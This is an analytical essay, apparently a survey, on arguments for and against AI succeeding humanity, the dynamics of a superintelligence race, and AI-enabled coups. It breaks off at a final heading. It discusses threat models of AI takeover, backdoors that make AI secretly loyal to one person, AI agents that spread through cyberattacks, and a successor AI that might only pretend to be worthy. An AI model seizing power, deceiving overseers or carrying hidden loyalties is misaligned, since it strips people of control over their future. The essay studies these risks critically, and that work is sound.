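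*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people already use language models. It does not treat deference as a problem in itself, which is sensible, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control of her life. It predicts that unaided workers will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the AI's values shape what they produce, human influence could shrink while people still appear to be doing the work.

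Other proposals concern whole populations of AI systems. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess whether a system has become able to evolve, as well as whether it is capable or deceptive. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues at RAND, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

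*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) shows why the number of AIs could matter. It models agents that gain resources through successful cyberattacks and suffer losses when defenders stop them. Agents that work alone multiply only if each one is capable enough. But when agents collaborate, larger groups succeed more often, so above a critical size the population grows even if no single agent improves. A test of ten agents could therefore find no danger in a system that would spread out of control with ten thousand. The paper recommends releasing agents in gradually larger numbers and estimating the critical size before reaching it.

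## What a post-human era would be, and whether it would be a loss

If humans lost control of the future, by force or gradually, the world might be wonderful, horrible or empty. Writers disagree about whether humans would survive in a post-human era, whether humans would decide anything important, and whether anybody would be conscious, in the sense of having experiences.

### Descriptions of life afterwards

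Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome. A post-human world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, much as people have uses for animals. They might run machines or perform the lower functions of a larger mind. A few might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to a human being.

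In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, and their memory of their origins tempers any injustice. People who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly and may even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Everyone can live as long as the universe allows. But Vinge thought a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

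Minds in that world could also copy and merge parts of themselves. If two friends merged for a week and then separated, both might remember making the same promise, and it would be unclear who had to keep it. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds with slow connections between them. That seems too strong, because although ideas such as promising may break down, agony would still be bad in a mind without clear boundaries. Vinge himself found the future of humanlike components frightening.

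The roboticist Hans Moravec was more cheerful about humans being replaced. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to look after us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like elderly parents. He wrote that after four billion years of competing with one another, our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", a line quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. He suggested that people who wanted to join the machines could have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer.

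In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what an economy of such copies might look like. Employers would keep copying the few hundred most productive people until wages fell to roughly the cost of running a copy. A typical copy would think about a thousand times as fast as a person and spend most of its time at work. Biological humans would retire. Those with investments would get rich quickly, because the economy would double every month or so, but those without might starve.

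Bostrom described an extreme case in *Superintelligence*, a civilization richer and more intricate than ours but with no conscious beings to enjoy its goods or discoveries. He called it a "Disneyland without children". He thought competition might produce it if minds kept handing tasks to cheaper, specialised programs until nothing conscious was left.

Humans might also live on as a protected minority. Elon Musk has said people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, according to *Being Against Handoverism*, an essay by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compares people in such a future to passengers in a very nice car. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, he suggests any work people still did would be a kind of play-acting.

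| Future | Do humans survive? | Do they decide anything important? | Is anyone conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike components (Vinge) | Perhaps not | No | Some components may be |
| Humans as their own successors (Vinge) | Yes, many of them greatly altered | The altered ones do | Yes |
| Mind children (Moravec) | For a while, or as copies | Not for long | He expected so |
| Copied human minds (Hanson) | Yes, if they own enough | Very little; the copies do | Yes, if a simulated brain can be |
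| Rich civilization with nobody in it (Bostrom) | No | No | No |
| Protected minority | Yes | Only their own local affairs | Humans are; the machines may not be |

Human defeat could lead to several of these futures, or to something with no value at all. An AI that seized power to prove theorems might cover the planet with computers that feel nothing. Its victory would not be evidence that it was a worthy successor.

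Enhancing humans could bring about a post-human era without anyone's defeat, but that era could still go badly for most humans. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" (a small program that starts a larger one) for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He has more recently said that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people rather than replace them. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* objects that billionaires would never let everyone else join them. Vinge similarly feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

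### The argument from kinship

Most arguments about AI and extinction are about what AI will do and why, not whether extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Some people who welcome AI replacing humanity reject that premise, so a better forecast would not change their minds.

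Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and encourages people to feel good about it. He told Patel that the universe has had four stages: dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and now life to designed minds. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who did understand it could change it deliberately, and their designs could design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this.

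A new stage is not necessarily better. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs also began a new stage of life on Earth, but it was a disaster for them. It is also doubtful that today's AI belongs to Sutton's age of design, because developers train models without understanding much of what goes on inside them.

His other argument is that AIs are our offspring, or at least that we can choose to see them that way. In remarks to the *Wall Street Journal*, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified by the idea, but a human child starts out weak, resembles its parents, and grows up among millions of people of similar strength. If people expected an AI to become more powerful than every government within a few years, they might want some precautions.

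Patel made a different objection, that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody should be comfortable handing the future to a generation of them. He added that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but he agreed that people might pass on general principles. He also said that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

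In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In Darwinian theory, he says, a descendant is any later thing that a similar earlier thing helped to cause, with or without DNA, and AIs already inherit a great deal of human culture. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards their descendants, so he thinks we should indulge AI.

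Hanson's definition of a descendant is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how we should treat one. Evolution also favoured male lions that kill other lions' cubs, which does not make killing cubs admirable. And because humans and AI will be alive at the same time, the same system could be both a descendant and a rival. Following his two habits would then mean treating it in opposite ways.

### Shiller's case for replacement

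Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does not rely on kinship. The philosopher argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction for the sake of those who would come after. The argument needs four premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
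2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial minds could use them to live far better lives than humans do.

Shiller defends the third premise with a comparison to climate change. Today's policies affect which couples meet and when they conceive, so the people who live in an overheated world two centuries from now would probably never have existed if we had acted differently. They can't complain that we made them worse off. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain. It must be wrong because we would be choosing a worse life for whoever comes to exist. If so, Shiller sees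 no good way to deny that we also have a reason to choose a better life for whoever comes to exist, including artificial beings.

The extinction Shiller defends would be voluntary, without force or suicide, and anyone who wanted children could have them. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller argues that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, though not necessarily a duty, and suggests that readers who find this absurd could take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

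Critics might say that human imperfections give life depth. Shiller replies that designers could build in any imperfections that were worth having, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but Shiller thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that didn't evolve to be easy to fix, and even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

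The reply about diversity weakens Shiller's own thesis the most. Shiller says designers could create beings more varied than humans, and people could keep small human communities for diversity's sake. If those communities used 1% of the Earth's resources, they could support about 80 million people at today's average use, and artificial minds would have the other 99%. Human extinction would then let the artificial population grow by only about 1%. If human survival has even a little value of its own, that gain would not justify extinction. A contributor to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* has the same intuition about nature. He would be elated if engineers made a forest whose bears and wolves never attacked people, but he would not want it to replace every forest on Earth.

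Shiller's premises therefore make a much stronger case for making room for happier beings than for removing the last human. They also apply to other animals. Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and use resources that could support happier artificial creatures.

### Worthy successors

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella puts less weight on happiness and more on power and wisdom. He thinks the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the subject and told a WIRED reporter that it was not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool, according to an excerpt reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society.

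On Faggella's podcast, the cosmologist Martin Rees made consciousness a condition, in an episode Faggella titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (*Martin Rees*). By Faggella's account, Rees would regard the loss of our species as less tragic than squandering the chance to seed a much more diverse future.

Faggella's standard is more demanding than Sutton's, since a machine could be intelligent and still fail it. But it is unclear who would apply the standard, since people could not check most of a far wiser mind's judgments, and that mind might only be pretending to be worthy. The word "you" also leaves open whose preference counts, and the guests in the mansion might gladly hand over the future when most other people would refuse.

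### The people already here

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made roughly this complaint. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that when Sutton said human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans", Bengio answered that people who think this way are "playing dice with humanity's future". About eight billion people have plans, families and a wish to go on living, and a few researchers have no right to gamble with that, even if they expect the result to be better.

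Greater wisdom wouldn't give the successors a right to rule either. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. He thinks legitimacy and self-determination matter more, and that this counts equally against government by AI. Ball says he keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgment. These are good reasons to keep the vote but weaker reasons to keep the future entirely for humans, because a happy and wise AI might also have a claim to a share of it.

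Ball, who calls himself "an unapologetic human chauvinist", also argues from history that civilization belongs to humans, who came up out of the mud, discovered morality and law, and built it. He admits that machines that have read nearly all of the written record are in some sense heirs too. This concedes a lot, because a newborn baby did not build civilization either and inherits it only through a relationship to those who did, which Sutton thinks AI also has.

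Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, gave the best-known defence of taking humanity's side. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge whether humans matter more than other creatures. Humans matter to humans, and he thought that was enough to make "it's a human being" a reason for helping someone. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted visitors from space who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask when deciding whether to help them.

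The usual objection is that a racist could say much the same about his race. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu had complained that Williams underestimated how closely favouring one's species resembles racism and sexism, and ignored how arbitrary it is which species one belongs to. Williams himself answered that racists usually feel they must invent further reasons, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, whereas people openly treat being human as a reason in itself. That is true of most people today, but plenty of societies have treated belonging to the tribe in the same way.

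Partiality is easier to defend if it has limits. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to get their own into a better school. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* describe Williams as a moderate in this sense, since he thought animals counted for something and did not excuse brutality towards them. On this reading, humans may refuse to die for the sake of happier successors, but they may not torture conscious AIs for small conveniences.

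### If the successors feel nothing

All the arguments for succession assume that the successors would have lives worth caring about. Shiller grants that doubt about whether they would be conscious is "very reasonable", especially the worry that we could never know. The best reason to expect artificial minds to have experiences is that similar internal processes might make them behave as we do. We believe that animals have experiences for the same reason. This reasoning would be fairly strong for a faithful copy of a human brain, but it is much weaker for a system trained on human writing, which would talk about joy and grief whether or not it felt them.

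Consciousness alone would not make AI successors an adequate substitute for humanity. A mind might feel intense pleasure for a billion years while counting grains of sand, and many people would not accept that as a replacement for friendship, curiosity and art. They would want to know what the successors did with their lives as well as how they felt.

A mistake about any of this would be permanent, which is a strong reason to wait. Suppose a future run by conscious successors is worth 2, a human future is worth 1, and a future of unfeeling machines is worth 0. If there is a 90% chance that the successors are conscious, replacing ourselves today is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, which already beats staying human. But suppose that a thousand years of research would settle the question. If we wait, we can replace ourselves when the answer is yes and stay when it is no, which is worth

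0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

If the future lasts a million years, the delay itself loses almost nothing, so waiting is better even for someone who is fairly confident and strongly in favour of succession. Waiting becomes the worse choice if humanity has more than about a 5% chance of destroying itself in the meantime and leaving nothing behind, or if research could not answer the question.

Consistent with this reasoning, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. If a virus or climate change brought humanity to the brink of extinction anyway, they think a successor that could carry on human values might be useful. This position treats artificial successors as a backup and gives no reason to hasten human extinction.

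### Same successors, different arrivals

Suppose everyone knows that humanity's successors would be happier and wiser than humans. In one scenario, the successors take over by killing eight billion people. In the other, people freely choose to have fewer children over many generations, and the successors gradually replace them.

Anyone who judges only by total well-being should find it hard to condemn the killing. If it lets 100 billion successors start their lives a century earlier, they gain 10 trillion years of life while humans lose at most 800 billion, which is a large net gain. Most people will take this as evidence that total well-being is not all that matters.

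Shiller rejects the killing, but the principle about future generations does not clearly rule it out. It applies when the harm to us is "comparatively" small, and even eight billion deaths might count as small next to a utopia that lasts forever. Shiller needs a separate rule that nobody may kill people to benefit others, however large the benefit. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but when the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

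Successors that killed us might also lack the wisdom that was supposed to justify replacing us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), written as part of a debate about animal experiments, argues that a species more moral than ours would adopt something like science fiction's "prime directive", which forbids interference with less developed civilizations. That may be too optimistic, since humans understand a good deal about ethics and still treat animals terribly. But if successors killed everyone when they could have waited, that would be strong evidence that they lacked that wisdom.

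The peaceful history is harder for opponents of succession to object to. Nobody dies early or breaks a promise, so objections about killing don't apply. Williams's question is also much less relevant, because there is no attack and people do not have to take sides. The remaining objection is that people value humanity's continuing. They might grieve for its end as the last speakers of a language might grieve for their language, even if their grandchildren were thriving in another. Humanity's end would be a real loss, but it is hard to argue that anyone has a duty to have children to prevent it.

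Humanity could die out through choices that people made freely, without anyone having consented to extinction. A couple who decide to have one child are agreeing only to a small family. But if each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

Free choice alone would probably not lead to human extinction, though. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to a community that kept having four children per couple. Those eight million people would double in number every generation and exceed eight billion after 300 years, if their descendants kept up the custom. A truly voluntary decline would therefore tend to leave some humans living alongside the successors, unless somebody eventually stopped them from having children.

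## Whether it matters who leads

People who regard the transition as certain often say that the only thing left to decide is who will lead it. They may mean which state or company builds superintelligence first, whether humans or machines are in charge afterwards, or whether augmented humans could lead instead of AI. Who builds it first may matter a great deal if the builder keeps control, in which case AI has not defeated humanity, but it may hardly matter if machines end up in charge.

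Some builders might keep control of their AI while others lose it. Who leads would then matter mainly because some builders are more careful than others. But a careful builder in a hurry may be no safer than a careless one, so how the leader gets ahead could matter as much as who it is.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he points to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292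 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a country that has them can threaten terrible damage even if it is losing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that threat too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), James Fearon, the political scientist whose theory of war Goldstein applied to AI, thinks nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence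 would struggle to overcome.

A decisive lead also matters little unless its holder uses it in time. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviets during that period, but no president ordered them. An AI lead might last longer if AI did the research, because the leader's systems would keep improving faster than everyone else's. But the leader might still be unwilling to attack a nuclear power on the basis of a forecast.

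Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could still trust its systems, while one only two months ahead would have no time to spare. He considers a treaty fanciful because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other responded. He would rather have democracies win and then offer their rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

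### The winner has to keep control

The argument for racing depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which sorts expert opinion into three views. Two of the writers work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but their classification is useful whatever one thinks of the campaign. The last column below adds what each view implies about leadership.

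| View | What happens to the first builder | Does it matter who that is? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Keeps control and can subdue every rival | Enormously |
| Extinction | Loses control, with disaster for everyone | Very little |
| Replacement | Gains wealth and influence but no overwhelming weapon | About as much as with other major technologies |

People who hold the dominance and extinction views largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. Many experts hedge between the two views. Aschenbrenner himself has written that unless researchers solve alignment, superintelligent systems might one day conspire to cut humans out. Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

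In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, oppose a race, though they expect the winner to gain a large advantage. They say an AI weapon might let a state dominate its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. They distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the state's mercy, and think superintelligence could provide one. The quickest way to build superintelligence would be to automate AI research completely, for example with 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

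Hendrycks and colleagues also think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control. Researchers could not rehearse the later stages without risking disaster, and safeguards for today's AI are only partly reliable. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They want a similar standard for AI, but fear that officials afraid of losing to a rival would accept a risk above 10%.

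### How bad would it be if a rival won?

Invented numbers can show how much depends on that dread. Suppose a country can race or be cautious. If it races, it has a 0.8 chance of leading, but whichever side leads has only a 0.6 chance of keeping control of its AI. If it is cautious, its chance of leading falls to 0.5, and the leader's chance of keeping control rises to 0.9. Leading with control is worth 1 to the country, and loss of control is worth 0 whoever is responsible. If r is the value of a rival's lead with control, the two policies are worth

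racing: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2r)

caution: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5r)

| Value of a rival's controlled lead | Racing | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Racing is better only if r is below about 0.09, that is, if the country thinks a rival controlling superintelligence would be almost as bad as nobody controlling it.

The example assumes that the rival becomes more careful too. If the rival kept rushing, and its chance of control when it led stayed at 0.6, caution would still score higher than racing when r is 0.4, at 0.57 compared with 0.53. The result depends more on how much caution reduces the country's chance of leading. If that chance fell to 0.3, racing would be very slightly better even when r is 0.4 and the rival is careful.

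Treating loss of control and a rival's victory as equally bad is also hard to defend, because loss of control might kill everyone in both countries. If the rival's victory is worth 0 and loss of control −0.2, caution is worth 0.43 and racing 0.40.

Governments might treat a rival's dominance as being as bad as human extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it, since 10% is less than 20%. This is a terrible choice for humanity, because most people are neither American nor Chinese and would be taking the risk for someone else's security.

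### How competition erodes safety

That example assumed the chances of keeping control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives them from the competition itself. Each of n teams has a skill level, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. A rival's lead worth 0.4 therefore corresponds to an enmity of 0.6.

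Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of another team is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

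If this value is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, taking no precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill.

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
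| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. The danger falls when skill matters more, because a team gains less by skipping precautions. If μ were 2, two teams that knew nothing would take every precaution even at full enmity. Surprisingly, knowing one another's skill also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to drop most of its precautions to stay in front.

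The model assumes that no team can withdraw and that disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions for a race between two states, and finds that a pause can serve each state's own interest if both fear loss of control enough. It also describes a harder situation for a responsible leader, in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the state behind it, which has less to lose or worries less, sees a chance to overtake.

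In this model too, greater certainty about who would win tends to encourage racing, so inspections could encourage it, depending on what they reveal. Inspectors would probably learn both whether a rival has stopped and how far along it is. Evidence that it has stopped makes it safer to stop as well, but evidence that it is a month behind may make stopping riskier.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

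Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed small.

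The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each has a problem. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing and America would not need to either. America might keep its progress secret, but the enormous amounts of power and equipment involved would be hard to hide, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. If the rival's spying works, it can copy what America builds and keep up, and if the spying fails, the rival has more reason to attack.

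A decisive advantage would also make AI harder to control. A country could pull far ahead only through a sudden jump in AI ability, because gradual progress would let other countries catch up or intervene. The larger the jump, the less likely that methods for controlling the old system will work on the new one.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a race would be safe. But a government would still have a reason to start early if it believed that its rival was ignoring superintelligence now and would take it seriously later, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner saw China in 2024. The advantage would not last if the government announced a Manhattan Project, though, because that would alert the rival.

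The danger of a preventive attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless research, but think governments might take the risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where war is already possible for other reasons.

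Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the peace through a plan they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance, first by secretly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. To reduce the danger of a wider war, governments would tell one another in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of the work inside.

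Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile launch is obvious. An AI project might cross the threshold through a better algorithm that no spy noticed, and a nervous government might attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Sabotage might still delay rivals, but a state that relied on it would need very good intelligence about their projects.

### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, doubts that China is in the race that many Americans fear. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He sees a race mainly among American companies, and he argues that some of them gain investment and lighter regulation by warning about China.

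American officials talk about an AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But American policy is less consistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

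There is also some evidence of Chinese ambition. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan does not show that the Chinese state is seeking world dominance, any more than Meta's plans show that the United States is. Ó hÉigeartaigh may well be right about how the story began, but it could still come true, because Chinese leaders who keep hearing that America is racing to dominate them have a reason to race too.

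How far the United States leads depends on the measure. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that the best Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as equivalent Nvidia chips, and he thought it uncertain how many China could make.

In the previous ten years, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so Aschenbrenner thought it might build the largest data centres faster. He also thought that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories and steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model.

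If spies can erase a country's lead, that lead doesn't give it time to work on safety. If AI took over AI research, the country with the most chips could still widen its lead by running the most automated researchers. But a rival with fewer chips might make up some of the difference by taking fewer precautions, as Aschenbrenner himself feared.

### Better us than others

Companies use a similar argument about one another. Anthropic has long maintained that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Amodei says democracies will prevail only if their companies have better models than companies in China. Amadori and colleagues quote a bolder prediction from a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If that were true, a careful company that fell behind would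 lose its influence for good, which gives even cautious companies a reason to hurry.

A careful company may do some good by leading. It can develop safety methods that others copy, and it has more influence with governments than a small laboratory would. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, and each new competitor puts pressure on the rest. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80% when enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A company that joins the race for the sake of safety has to do enough good to offset the risk it adds.

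On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. As The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

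The complaint about pausing is the most serious objection to the "better us" argument. A safety-minded leader is supposed to be useful because it can give up part of its lead when the danger grows. If it will pause only when its competitors do, the public benefits much less from its lead. Anthropic could answer that if it paused alone, a less careful company would take its place. That may be true, but Anthropic could give the same answer however large the danger became.

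Common rules avoid this problem, because a company doesn't fall behind by following rules that its competitors must follow too. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Good audits could improve every signer's chance of keeping control without changing who leads. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and all six companies are American.

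Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be valuable, since a company that learns how a competitor lost control of a system may become more cautious. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the declaration does little about the race between the two countries most likely to lead.

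### Obedient AI and human tyranny

Even a leader with perfect control over its AI could be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. The first would be human tyranny rather than human defeat, but most people would lose their influence in either case.

Coups usually need many accomplices, and some may refuse, as the KGB's Alpha unit did in 1991, whereas obedient machines would not. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few executives or officials might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution. Someone inside an AI project might also make its systems secretly loyal to one person. Copies could then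 work throughout a government, serving that person while appearing to follow the law. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which someone who has hidden a back door in a superintelligence suddenly uses it to take over.

This weakens the case for racing on behalf of democracy. A secret crash programme would give a few people control of an extremely powerful technology, with little public oversight. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory might therefore destroy the system of government it was supposed to protect. They may be too pessimistic, since Congress and the courts have survived secret weapons programmes. But a president might be able to replace the civil service, the police and the army with advanced AI, which was not possible with an atomic bomb.

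One remedy is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. People could still keep such an AI under control, because it can refuse an order without resisting when they correct it or switch it off. Deciding who should have that control is harder. If a president ordered an AI to ignore a court and the court ordered it to ignore the president, its designers would need to have decided beforehand which one it should obey.

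MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and make sure many groups have access to the best AI. This partly conflicts with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Governments could reduce the conflict by giving parliaments, courts, opposition parties and universities monitored access to the best models without letting them copy the weights.

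### Could augmented humans lead instead?

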